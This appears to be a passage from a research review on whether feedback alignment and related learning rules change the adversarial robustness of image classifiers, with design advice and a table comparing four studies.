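The second step is the hardest. Training networks with each rule at many learning rates and training lengths, then plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy, is better than stopping backpropagation early to match the accuracies. Early stopping would compare a half-trained network with a fully trained one. A rule that improves robustness should have the higher curve over a wide range of clean accuracies.

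Using new feedback matrices for each run matters because Refinetti and colleagues found that networks sharing them end up with similar weights. Five runs with the same matrices could agree closely even if their result might not hold for feedback alignment in general. A backpropagation network trained with Adam would also help by showing how large a difference an ordinary change of optimiser makes.

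No published study appears to meet all six conditions. These four hold the architecture fixed and come closest in different ways:

| Study | Clean accuracy | Attacker's gradient | AutoAttack | Gradient-free attacks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Sengupta, non-spiking FA | within about 3 points of BP | forward weights | no | no | five |
| Tristany Farinha and colleagues | matched at 13 levels on MNIST | forward weights, probably saturated | no | no | five |
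| Berriche and colleagues | similar, but noisy | probably feedback weights | no | yes, query limit not given | not reported |
| Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, ResNet-56s | similar for sign-symmetry, much lower for FA | probably feedback weights | its PGD and Square | yes | not reported |

The equilibrium propagation study by Mansingh and colleagues used better attacks than any of these, but its two networks had different architectures. Ma and colleagues' comparison of optimisers is closer to the right design. It compared networks with similar accuracy, repeated the runs and used strong attacks, and researchers could use almost the same design to compare learning rules.

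Lin and Sengupta's non-spiking CIFAR-10 networks are small and already have copies with ordinary backward passes. Running AutoAttack on those copies at a few small values of $\varepsilon$ would take little computation and would give the first good evidence on whether FA changes robustness.
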